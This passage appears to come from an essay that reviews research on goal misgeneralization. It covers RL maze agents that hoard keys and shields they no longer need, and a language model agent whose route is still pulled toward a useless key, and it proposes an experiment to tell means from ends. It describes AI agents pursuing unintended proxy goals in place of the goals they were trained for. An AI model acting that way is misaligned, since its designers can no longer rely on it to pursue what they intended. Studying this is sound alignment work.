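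The closest evidence comes from agents without options. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze in which an agent needs a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it is already carrying.

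This agent received no reward for collecting keys, so an agent can value a means too highly even without a bonus for it. But the experiment doesn't establish that keys had become an end. The agent may have carried over an estimate of a key's value that was right in training, when another key nearly always let it open another chest. If it had gone on learning in the new mazes and stopped collecting spare keys, an out-of-date estimate would be the better explanation.

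*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent whose only goal is to open chests with one that also treats collecting keys as a goal in itself. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two do almost equally well, because the second agent soon runs out of keys to collect and opens chests. Testing only in such mazes would therefore reveal very little about the agent's goals. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the second agent takes long detours to collect keys.

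*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent collects apples and uses shields to protect itself from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes, where it no longer needed them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost the same as one trained on 200-step episodes. More varied training therefore taught the agent when shields were useful, which suggests that the first agent had too little experience to distinguish the means, shields, from the goal, apples.

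A language model can show such an attraction without having learned the task from reward. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model reliably fetched a key to open a door that blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the model's route. The model may simply associate keys with progress in puzzles because its training text included many of them.

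A direct test would train an agent with several learned options until it regularly went through a subgoal. The experimenter would then remove the reward beyond the subgoal, leaving learning switched on and giving the chooser no bonus. If the agent visited the subgoal less as the values fell, it had valued the subgoal as a means. If it kept visiting, the experimenter could block the usual route and offer a reward elsewhere, to see whether the agent would look for another way to the subgoal and give up the reward to reach it.
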